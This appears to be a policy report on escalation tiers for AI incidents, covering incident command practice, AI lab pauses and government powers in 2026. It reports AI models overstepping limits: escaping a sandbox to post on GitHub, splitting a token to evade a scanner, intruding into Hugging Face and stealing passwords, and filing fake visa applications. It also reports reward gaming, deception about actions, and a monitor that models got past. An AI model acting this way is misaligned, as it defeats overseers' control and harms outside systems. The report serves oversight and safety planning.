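The developer should also treat missing or unreliable logs as a loss of control. Otherwise it could repeat the mistake with the water gauge and be reassured by a reading that the emergency had made meaningless.

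The first measure should cover everything the agents could plausibly reach, such as other machines that accept the same passwords. If customers have to move their work, the developer should not move them to another version of the same model, because the next order might shut that down too. Customers who can't safely lose the service, such as hospitals that use the model to monitor patients, need a replacement they have already tested and staff who know how to switch to it.

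## Who declares an incident in software operations and emergency management?

At Fukushima, the prefecture and the national government did not coordinate their first evacuation orders. Fire agencies in California had run into similar confusion four decades earlier and developed the Incident Command System (ICS), which makes clear who is in charge of an emergency. Software companies later adapted it for outages, and at some of them any employee can start an emergency response.

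### From wildfires to a national system

Over 13 days in 1970, 773 wildfires in Southern California killed 16 people and destroyed 722 homes, according to Wildfire Today. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* describes how the fire agencies tried to cooperate but had trouble communicating and coordinating. They had different command structures, and too many people reported to one supervisor, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)*. In 1971 Congress funded a project, later called FIRESCOPE, to design a better system.

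FIRESCOPE began in Southern California, expanded to the whole state and was gaining national recognition by the 1980s, according to Cal OES's *The History of FIRESCOPE in California*. The attacks of 11 September 2001 showed how much federal, state and local agencies needed to coordinate, and in February 2003 the President ordered a National Incident Management System (NIMS), which includes the Incident Command System (ICS).

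The incident commander is the one person who directs the response. When several agencies have jurisdiction, or an incident crosses political boundaries, the agencies can form a unified command and direct the response together. *Transfer of Command*, a lesson from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives an example in which police want to preserve a crime scene while other responders need to check for hazardous materials. The commander considers a unified command of fire, medical, police and public works officials.

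FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristics* suggests a span of control of about five people per supervisor, though only as a guideline. At that ratio, a commander can direct 125 people through two layers of supervisors. Command can pass to someone else as an incident grows or goes on for a long time. The new commander should receive a full briefing, and everyone working on the incident should learn who is in charge.

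FEMA's *NIMS Incident Complexity Guide* (2021) sorts incidents into five types, with Type 1 the most complex.

| Type | How long it may last | Command structure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A few hours | A commander alone | Vehicle fire |
| 4 | Up to 24 hours | A commander, perhaps with team leaders | Large commercial fire |
| 3 | Several days to over a week | A command staff and at least one section chief | Tornado that damages a small part of a town |
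| 2 | Several days to two weeks | All senior positions filled | River flood across a whole section of a city |
| 1 | Two weeks to over a month | All senior positions filled, many with deputies | Pandemic |

Most incidents stay near the bottom of the scale. Firefighters control more than 95% of unwanted wildland fires in the first attack or an extension of it, according to the National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC).

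The guide lists an incident's effects separately from the size of the response, because in a fast-growing incident the response often lags behind. Responders should therefore choose the type from the effects, since a disaster could otherwise look minor because few people had arrived.

FEMA intended the guide for planning and training, not for decisions during an emergency. It accepts that two jurisdictions may give the same incident different types. The instructions also seem to contain a mistake. They tell users to move up to Type 4 if an incident shows most of the effects listed for Type 5. A vehicle fire shows most of those effects, so read literally, the instructions make it Type 4, although the guide gives it as an example of Type 5. Anyone writing an AI scale could catch such mistakes by testing the instructions on familiar cases.

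### Separating command from repair

Google based its incident system on ICS. According to Google's *Managing Incidents*, the commander assigns the work and keeps track of the whole incident. An operations lead directs the repairs, and a communications lead updates staff, executives and customers. A planning lead arranges handovers and records temporary changes so someone can reverse them later. The commander keeps any role that nobody else has taken, so one person can run a small incident.

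Only the operations team should change the system. Google gives an invented example in which an engineer joins the response to an outage late and makes a change he is sure will help, without telling the person leading the repair. The last working servers restart and then fail.

The commander should leave the repairs to others. Great Circle's *Why is it important to separate the Incident Commander and Tech Lead* (2018), which draws on experience at Google, calls combining command with technical leadership "a recipe for trouble" because it is hard to switch between the two. For example, an engineer absorbed in working out why an AI agent misbehaved could easily miss that the agent had reached a second company.

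Handovers are just as explicit. The outgoing commander asks, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the other person confirms.

### Severity levels and the rules for declaring

PagerDuty sells software that alerts on-call staff. Its *Severity Levels* publishes a generic version of the company's own levels, with a response for each.

| Level | Typical problem | Response |
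|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | Critical failure affecting many customers, or a flaw exposing their data | Call a commander, involve executives and notify the public |
| SEV-2 | Many customers cannot use the product, or the company can't monitor properly for major incidents | Call a commander and start a major incident response |
| SEV-3 | Partial loss of function, or a problem likely to become SEV-2 | Urgent alert to the team that owns the service |
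| SEV-4 | Minor problem that does not stop customers using the product | Less urgent alert to the same team |
| SEV-5 | Cosmetic fault | Ticket for later repair |

Impaired monitoring counts as SEV-2 even if customers haven't noticed a problem. This rule resembles a trigger based on loss of cooling at a nuclear plant.

Any PagerDuty employee may start the response at any time, and should do so if unsure whether the problem needs one. PagerDuty's *What is an Incident?* says the severity can wait until later. At Google, the person who declares an incident typically becomes its first commander. One Google team declares an incident if the answer to any of three questions is yes:

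- Does fixing the problem require a second team?
- Can customers see the outage?
- Is the problem still unsolved after an hour of concentrated analysis?

If PagerDuty's responders cannot decide between two severity levels, they assign the more severe one and leave any debate for the review afterwards. They can lower the level as they learn more.

Under these rules, a junior engineer doesn't have to wait for a manager's permission, proof of the cause or agreement on severity before declaring an incident. An unnecessary declaration does little harm, as PagerDuty's *Incident Severity Classification* argues. Suppose a false alarm occupies six people for half an hour, or three hours of work in total, and an hour's delay in a real emergency does as much harm as losing 100 hours of work. Declaring now rather than in an hour is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 3% chance that the emergency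 is real.

At these companies, declaring an incident mainly brings people together, whereas WHO's declaration of phase 6 in 2009 activated vaccine contracts. The calculation would be very different if a declaration automatically shut down a data centre. However, PagerDuty also lets responders take riskier actions at higher severities. Together with the rule to assume the higher level, this could permit a risky repair for what turns out to be a minor fault. An AI company could let anyone call in responders without letting them order measures that are hard to reverse.

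The commander also has to declare the incident over, or people will assume it is still going on. In October 2017, PagerDuty's internal clocks drifted out of step. More than ten hours after the first alert, the commander confirmed with each on-call engineer that their service had recovered, closed the conference call, declared the incident complete and assigned a team to review it.

Even at PagerDuty, the declaration was slow. The first alert came at 7:53 p.m. and a second team was working on the problem by 8:20, but nobody declared a major incident until 9:49. The effect on customers was very small, which may be why nobody felt much urgency.

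### Two incidents at Google

Google's *Incident Response* describes a case in which nobody declared an incident. On 22 May 2017, a developer noticed that new software for Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, was requesting data every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the release. A colleague linked the problem to a known bug, so the team raised the servers' limit on requests and resumed the release. But the bug was not the main cause. By 3 June the software had reached every device, and half of users' requests failed that weekend.

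The team kept working through the ordinary bug tracker, and the errors stopped on 4 June only after a manager raised the limit again. Google concluded in its review that declaring an incident early would have prevented the miscommunication between two groups of developers that misdirected their work. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it resumed its tests in July 2026.

Declaring an incident early is not enough if the commander doesn't direct the response. In another case, an engineer received an alert at 6:41 a.m. that customers in Europe could not create new groups of machines on Google's cloud. She declared an incident 25 minutes later but then joined the troubleshooting, while her colleagues investigated on their own without coordination. After 9:10, with a dozen people in the chat channel, she handed command to a more experienced colleague, who assigned roles.

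By 9:56 the team knew roughly where the fault was, but they didn't fix it until 12:11. Google concluded that rolling back to an earlier working version would have ended the outage by 10 a.m. It calls this kind of measure a generic mitigation, a blunt action that responders can take before they fully understand the cause. Generic mitigations can disrupt other things, and staff have to build the tools for them in advance. Cutting a group of agents off from outside networks would be a comparable measure for an AI developer.

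### One outage at three companies

On 12 June 2025 a faulty change disabled much of Google's cloud. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, lost a storage system that many of its products used. GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost several services too. The times below come from Hartman and Desai's *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (2025) and GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025).

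| Time (UTC) | Cloudflare | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| 17:50 | | Services begin to fail |
| 17:52 | One team sees new devices fail to register and declares an incident | |
| 18:06 | Teams merge their separate incidents and raise the priority to P1 | Alerts arrive; staff open an incident at Severity 2 |
| 18:16 | | Raised to Severity 1 |
| 18:21 | Raised to P0, which is more urgent than P1 | |
| 18:44 | | First signs of recovery |
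| 20:23 | Services begin to recover | |
| 20:28 | Normal service returns | |
| 20:46 | | Full recovery |
| 22:42 | | Incident resolved after nearly two hours of monitoring |

Cloudflare's first team declared an incident 13 minutes before alerts reached other teams. The early declaration made it easier to see that several apparently separate faults had one cause. Both companies declared an incident before they were certain and raised the severity as they learned more.

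Their main difficulty was relying on the systems that had failed. GitLab's handbook was offline, and staff struggled to remember whom to contact and how to escalate. GitLab also stored its monitoring data with Google, so its measurements became patchy. At Cloudflare, an emergency override for disconnecting customers' devices from one of its services stopped working because it needed the storage that was unavailable. An AI company's list of dependencies should therefore cover its shutdown controls and its copy of the escalation ladder.

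### Reasons to under-declare

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished rolling out a prepared off switch within 40 minutes, according to Google's report as quoted in TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. But Google did not acknowledge the outage on its public status page until 18:49, 59 minutes after GitLab's services began to fail. The delay may have come from slow procedures rather than worry about Google's reputation, but in either case GitLab's responders lacked the information during that time.

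Severity levels can discourage teams from declaring an incident or rating it as severe. At PagerDuty, a SEV-1 involves executives and a public notice. If a manager also counted SEV-1s against a team's targets, the team would be tempted to call the next one a SEV-2. It is hard to know how often this happens, because undeclared incidents leave few records.

People can also declare incidents too often. Great Circle's *When declaring an incident becomes everyone’s favorite workaround* describes staff who declare them to get around a ban on software changes or to move their problem up another team's queue. It recommends giving staff another way to do these things.

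Companies could discourage under-declaring by not using the number of incidents as a target. They could track the time between the first warning and the declaration. This rewards people for speaking up early, but teams might then delay recording the first warning.

### Does incident command work?

Google reports that its system reduced the average time to recovery, but gives no figures. Companies that organise their responses well probably also have better monitoring and more experienced engineers, so the effect of the command structure is hard to isolate. PagerDuty has a commercial interest in the subject.

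Research on ICS in disasters has had less encouraging results. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) examined nine disasters to which FEMA sent search and rescue teams and found that ICS was only a partial solution. It worked best when responders belonged to an existing community, faced familiar demands and had few improvised groups or arrangements to deal with. They expected that the national plan to use ICS for every part of disaster management would fall short.

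A later review by Jensen described the research as scant and found signs that the system's usefulness may be limited. *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2017) attributes the conflicting assessments partly to differences in the scale of the disasters and in how well agencies implemented the system. Its performance at a small fire with a trained crew is therefore poor evidence of how it would perform in a hurricane.

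An outage inside one software company fits the favourable conditions fairly well, because the engineers know one another and handle such problems regularly. An AI emergency across several companies and countries would fit them much less well, because the responders might never have worked together and the problem could be new to all of them. Joint exercises would help responders learn to work together but would only partly prepare them for a new kind of problem.

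### Where a commander's authority ends

On 12 June 2025 Cloudflare's responders could raise the incident's priority, turn off some of their own checks and start moving data elsewhere, but they could not repair Google's cloud. GitLab's responders could not open a support request in the usual way because Google's website for support requests was down.

Fire and police agencies can form a unified command because each has legal authority over part of the emergency. A software company's commander has authority only over the company's own staff and systems, not over other firms or the public. During the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, only OpenAI could stop its agents, and only Hugging Face could cancel the passwords they had stolen from it. For the first week, neither company knew that it needed the other to act.

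## Who has restricted AI systems so far, and who could order more?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their own work several times in 2026, usually after their models misbehaved. The only major outside restriction came in June, when US Commerce Department export controls took two Anthropic models off the market for nearly three weeks. No published escalation ladder governed these decisions, and the developers mostly decided for themselves when to resume.

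### OpenAI's restrictions

The first restriction covered an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. A few employees were using it when it began to get around its limits. In one test, its instructions were to post its results only to the company's chat system, but the benchmark's rules called for a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it split an access token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

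OpenAI paused access to the model, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Engineers then built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When they replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before. OpenAI judged all the failures they missed to be low-severity, but that rating seems too low for one in which the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to stop on its part of the cluster. The command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access after these tests but did not publish how long the pause had lasted.

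The next restrictions followed the Hugging Face intrusion in July. OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

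According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller runs on 1 September. In August OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it would end, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had planned a two-week slowdown from the start or had needed that long for repairs.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and halted training, evaluation and internal tool-using work on its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Work resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier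 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days, so it would have begun on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's internet access to 2 September, which does not fit that count and may be an error for 20 September.

On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond its authorised task, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). This was closer to a cancellation than a pause, because OpenAI named no test the model could pass to be released and said it would work on making later models safer. The announcement came a day before the company's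 developer conference (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*), so the decision probably had a commercial cost. OpenAI has not published the standard that the model failed, so outsiders cannot check whether earlier models met it.

### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic's first interventions of the year came before any public incident. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it began a freeze of about a month on changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and fixed those environments before using them again.

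On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. A testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests and paused outside tests of unreleased models for what Reuters reported as "several weeks". It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

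Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what had to change before work resumed. Anthropic installed a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to commit to sealed environments, written limits on what a model may attack, and live monitoring. By 31 August, outside tests and most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

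Two weeks earlier, on 14 August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if staff followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its pause in riskier training was probably already in force. This doesn't strictly contradict its later statement, because a company can stop some training environments without stopping a model. But a reader in mid-August would have concluded that OpenAI had paused and Anthropic had not. Shared names for the tiers would have made that mistake less likely.

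| Restriction | Trigger | Duration | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | It evaded limits on outside access | Not published | Better results when engineers replayed earlier failures |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Hugging Face intrusion; signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
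| OpenAI: tool-using work on its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Company's confidence in new safeguards |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Indefinite | None announced |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | Reward gaming and faulty environments | About a month | Staff recertify each repaired environment |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests | Three break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Testers adopt new practices |
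| Anthropic: riskier training environments | The same break-ins | Several weeks, longer for some | New monitor or manual review |

### Were these measures a ladder?

The measures can be ranked by scope, from limits on internal access to one model up to limits on nearly all work on the most capable models. But their strength did not match the seriousness of the events. The July intrusion was more serious than the September incident, yet OpenAI's response in September was at least as broad.

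This was reasonable because the September failure came after OpenAI had rebuilt its isolation and monitoring, so it was evidence that the repairs had not worked. A written ladder could make this a rule, for example by counting a second failure of the same safeguard within three months as one tier higher. OpenAI seems to have reached the same conclusion by judgement, which worked this time, but cloud providers and customers had no way to anticipate the decision.

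The companies wrote some durable rules. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. If the monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so disagreement among the teams leads to a pause. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring and set exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning. The companies rarely set such explicit conditions for ending the other measures.

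The companies may also have fuller, unpublished plans. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays a report that leading developers have privately rehearsed for AI systems disrupting banks, telecommunications or power. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises. Only a company's own staff can use a private plan to decide what to do when a tier changes.

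### Who decides inside each company

No account of these restrictions names the person who ordered them. Saachi Jain, head of safety systems at OpenAI, explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision to reporters, but that does not establish who made it.

Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework also contains something close to a trigger, because it requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders never saw that rule work by itself. OpenAI slowed down while it was still unsure about Astra, and on 1 September it announced both that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

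Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given the main decisions to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and a separate trust kept informed. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones could take the lead.

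That is a serious objection to a long pause by one company. It is a much weaker objection to stopping a faulty test for two weeks, and Anthropic did stop such tests after dropping the pledge. Dropping the pledge matters most for the upper tiers of a ladder, where a pause would last long enough for competitors to catch up or move ahead. Anthropic's leaders would have to choose such a pause despite the harm to the company, because their policy no longer requires it.

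### What governments can order

The clearest example of a government using legal force is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model and a related model, Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered some of Anthropic's own staff. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, but it disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

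The department lifted the controls on 30 June, a few days after allowing a partial return of Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests. Alignment with US interests is a much vaguer test than whether the company had fixed the flaw.

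The episode shows that a government can remove a model from the market within hours under existing law. But export controls were designed for another purpose and can fit AI emergencies badly. They govern who receives a technology, so such an order could cut off paying customers and leave a dangerous internal test running. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, and the suspension affected customers including companies that defend against cyberattacks.

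Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. Most of the 2026 incidents took place during training or testing. The Commission could keep a model like GPT-6.1 Astra away from European customers, but it would have had more trouble stopping the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

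In the United States, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Later in October, the force told developers that national security required them to report incidents and repair the damage. Anthropic had just disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that one agent had reported a fictitious murder to the Philadelphia police.

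The Force's statement included no means of enforcement or sanctions, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reported that Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was still considering mandatory reporting. This suggests that the demand created no new legal duty. A company might still comply, since the same administration had shut down two of Anthropic's models four months earlier. The accord that leading developers signed with the White House in September is also voluntary. The AI Kill Switch Act, mentioned by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, is a bill in Congress and gives nobody any power yet.

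British plans are at an earlier stage. Late in 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four safeguards: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and hopes for an international agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* mentions no new power to stop a model. With the prime minister as chair, the committee could quickly settle who speaks for the government, but it would still need a law to make an unwilling company comply with its decisions.

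| Body | Action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Yes, with fines |
| US Commerce Department | Restrict foreign nationals' access | Yes; used in June 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Demand incident reports and repairs | No sanctions stated |
| UK cabinet committee | Coordinate policy | No power over models announced |

### Who should be able to raise a tier?

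Developers can act fastest because they have the logs and the controls and don't need to prove anything to a court before stopping their own tests. They also bear the cost of stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026, which gave them a reason to avoid long delays, although a reputation for losing control of models would also hurt a share sale. Their record that year is mixed. OpenAI gave up a release the day before a conference, but it had resumed its tests in early July without understanding what its agents were doing.

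Governments can compel a company that refuses to act and can coordinate several companies at once, but developers hold most of the evidence. To reduce this gap, Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, calls for a council of developers and intelligence and security officials to meet weekly and examine incidents and near-misses (*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Oman Observer, 2026). Its assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response and raise the gravest risks with the president.

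Making one official accountable would avoid confusion like that in Corpus Christi, where the city and the governor disputed who was in charge. Easterly argues that her plan needs no new agency or statute. That would make it quick to set up, but the official could call a meeting about a dangerous model but could not stop it. The council would also rely on developers to report their own near-misses, and they cannot report those they have not recognised. OpenAI, for example, did not know for several days that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

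An independent body would have less reason than a developer to play down an incident, and less reason than a politician to exaggerate one. The closest existing examples are METR, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, which investigate or test models but cannot order a company to stop. Their access depends on agreements such as METR's with Anthropic, which initially runs for eight weeks. Independent bodies can also make mistakes. The British institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

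An automatic trigger doesn't depend on someone being willing to act despite the possible effect on a share price. It works well for narrow measures that staff can reverse, such as blocking one action or ending one task. But Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most serious of its incidents because the model's reasoning led it to treat the real internet as a simulation. A separate monitor that blocks actions live reliably caught this behaviour. People can also dismiss a correct alert, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they treated accurate warnings about faulty training environments as false positives.

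These arrangements can work together, but letting more bodies raise a tier also means more false alarms. Suppose four bodies can each raise it, and each has a 5% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 19%. Having more bodies also makes a missed emergency less likely. If each would miss a real emergency 30% of the time, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. The reduction would be smaller in practice because all four would depend partly on the same developer's records.

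That trade is worth making for the lower tiers, where a false alarm wastes a few hours of work. An on-call engineer, a monitor or an outside tester should each be able to stop a test. But shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on should require a named official with the legal power to order it, acting on evidence that, if time allows, someone other than the developer has checked.

US state governors have the most sweeping powers. In October 2026 the Cato Institute argued that a governor should need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, before declaring an AI emergency. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a developer's internal warning that no outsider had examined. This standard is sensible for a power to commandeer property, but much too strict for an order to preserve logs or disconnect one cluster, because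 in early July 2026 an internal warning at OpenAI was the only evidence anyone had.

### Who should be able to lower it?

The people best placed to raise a tier are often badly placed to decide when to lower it. A developer loses money every day that training is paused, so it has a reason to restart early. Officials have a reason to keep an alert in place too long, as the years of yellow terrorism alerts showed.

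OpenAI decided for itself when to end its September halt. Before resuming, it had its own agents attack its research environments, and they found ways to escape isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed those weaknesses and resumed training without internet access. On 22 October, three weeks after training restarted, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not yet confirmed that every problem was gone.

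Waiting for the reviewers' report would have stretched an 11-day halt to more than a month, which would be hard to justify if the remaining flaws were minor. A compromise would let the developer restart work that cannot reach outside systems, but require an independent check before it restores network access or resumes its riskiest tests. OpenAI's decision to resume offline already follows the first part of this plan.

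Anthropic restarted outside tests before it had finished working out why its models had attacked real systems. Its later investigation found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. The investigation found no single root cause, and it led the company to retract its suggestion that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. Resuming was still defensible, because sealed environments and live monitoring protect outsiders whatever the cause. But the restart depended almost entirely on those safeguards, so whoever approved it should have been able to show that someone had tested them.

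At the smallest scale, OpenAI lets the user of a long-running agent inspect a paused session and continue it. This is convenient when the monitor has paused the session by mistake, but the user wants the task finished and may approve an action that endangers somebody else. If the pause involves another organisation's systems, a second person should have to agree before the session continues.

The Cato Institute proposes that a governor's emergency declaration lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days, and that each renewal require a new vote and fresh evidence. A governor could still act in the first hours of a crisis. The institute points out that several states adopted such limits only after disputes over COVID-19. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

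The demand for fresh evidence could end containment of an AI system too early, because if containment is working, there may be no new incidents to show the legislature. Lawmakers should therefore ask whether anyone has found and fixed the cause, as well as whether more harm has occurred. A lapse should end the governor's extra powers without automatically reconnecting the system. To allow this, the law could keep a narrow order in force that covers only the model and the network connections involved, and the developer could challenge that order in court.

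## Can people move between tiers fast enough for machine-speed failures?

An official with clear authority to raise a tier can still raise it too late. Responders have to detect that an incident is growing, decide what to do and carry it out before the incident reaches the next tier. If those three steps take longer than the incident takes to escalate, the response will always be a tier behind.

Suppose the number of affected systems doubles every *d* minutes. Growing from *N*₁ systems to *N*₂ takes *d* × log₂(*N*₂/*N*₁) minutes, so the timing condition is:

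detection time + decision time + action time < *d* × log₂(*N*₂/*N*₁)

If one tier begins at 10 affected systems and the next at 1,000, an incident must double about 6.6 times to get from one to the next. That takes about 3.3 hours if the number of affected systems doubles every 30 minutes, and about 33 minutes if it doubles every 5. A four-hour human decision cycle is too slow in both cases. Even if detection and action took no time, that cycle would be fast enough only if each doubling took more than about 36 minutes.

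These numbers are illustrative. Real incidents don't grow so steadily, and they slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines.

The formula also shows how early a trigger has to be. Suppose responders need an hour and want to act before the incident reaches 1,000 systems. If the number of affected systems doubles every 30 minutes, they must start when it reaches 250. If it doubles every 5 minutes, they would have to start at about a quarter of one system, which means before the incident begins. At that speed, a trigger based on the number of affected systems can't work. The developer would need a trigger that occurs earlier, such as losing the ability to stop its own agents, or a measure that doesn't wait for a person.

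### How fast do AI incidents move?

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was fairly slow by this measure. If the agents had started with one production worker and spread to 41 over two days at a constant exponential rate, the number would have doubled about every nine hours, which leaves time for a four-hour decision. But this average can hide sudden jumps, because one stolen password may give access to many machines at once. Most of the delay was in detection, which took OpenAI more than a week.

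OpenAI's new targets for responding to its monitors allow up to an hour before a pause. In that hour, an incident that doubles every 30 minutes would grow fourfold, and one that doubles every 5 minutes would grow about 4,000-fold.

Researchers disagree about how quickly an AI emergency would unfold. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. Gruetzemacher warns that some kinds could happen faster than people can make decisions. Both could be right about different incidents, and a ladder designed for gradual incidents would fail in fast ones. Power grids and stock exchanges already face failures that happen too fast for people to respond, and both use tiers that trigger automatically.

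### Automatic cuts on power grids

The power cuts that ERCOT ordered in Texas in February 2021 depended on people. Behind them was an automatic system called under-frequency load shedding, which NERC (2014) describes as a last resort for preserving the grid. It works in steps:

1. A large generating unit fails, and the grid's frequency starts to fall.
2. At a preset frequency, such as 59.5 hertz, devices called relays disconnect a first block of customers.
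3. If the frequency keeps falling, other relays disconnect a second block at 59.0 hertz and a third at 58.5.
4. If that is still not enough, operators have only extreme measures left, such as splitting the grid into separate islands.

The frequencies in this example come from *UFC 3-540-02N*, a US facilities manual, which calls three steps the most common arrangement. The relays act automatically because the frequency may drop faster than an operator can respond. According to ABB's manual for its *RER620* relay, a small section cut off from a large grid can lose up to 3 hertz per second. At that rate, the frequency would pass all three steps in half a second.

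People still make the important decisions, but years earlier. According to ENTSO-E's *Technical background for LFDD* (2014), European planners choose the frequencies of the first and last steps, the total load to cut and the size of each block, and they allow for the time the relays need to react. A relay that measures how quickly the frequency is changing has to wait long enough to rule out electrical noise. A longer wait prevents some false trips but lets a real drop in frequency go further.

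In Texas the automatic cuts began at 59.3 hertz, just below the lowest frequency reached in February 2021. But the generators' nine-minute countdown to disconnecting began at 59.4. The frequency could therefore have stayed at 59.35 long enough for those generators to disconnect, without triggering any automatic cuts.

Officials later asked whether 59.3 hertz was the best value and whether some cuts should begin at 59.4, according to ERCOT's *TAC Emergency Conditions List* (2021). They also asked whether local companies should have up to 30 minutes to carry out some orders, more than three times as long as the countdown. ERCOT's *Change UFLS Stages and Load Relief Amounts* (2023) reports that the state's utility commission approved new steps and amounts in October 2023.

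Each threshold was defensible by itself, but the two worked badly together. An AI developer could make the same mistake by setting the activity level that automatically stops its agents above the level at which its monitors start losing records.

### Market halts and the flash crash

Circuit breakers on stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall by a set amount. US exchanges introduced them after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) describes how the exchanges kept changing the thresholds.

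| Approved | Triggers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
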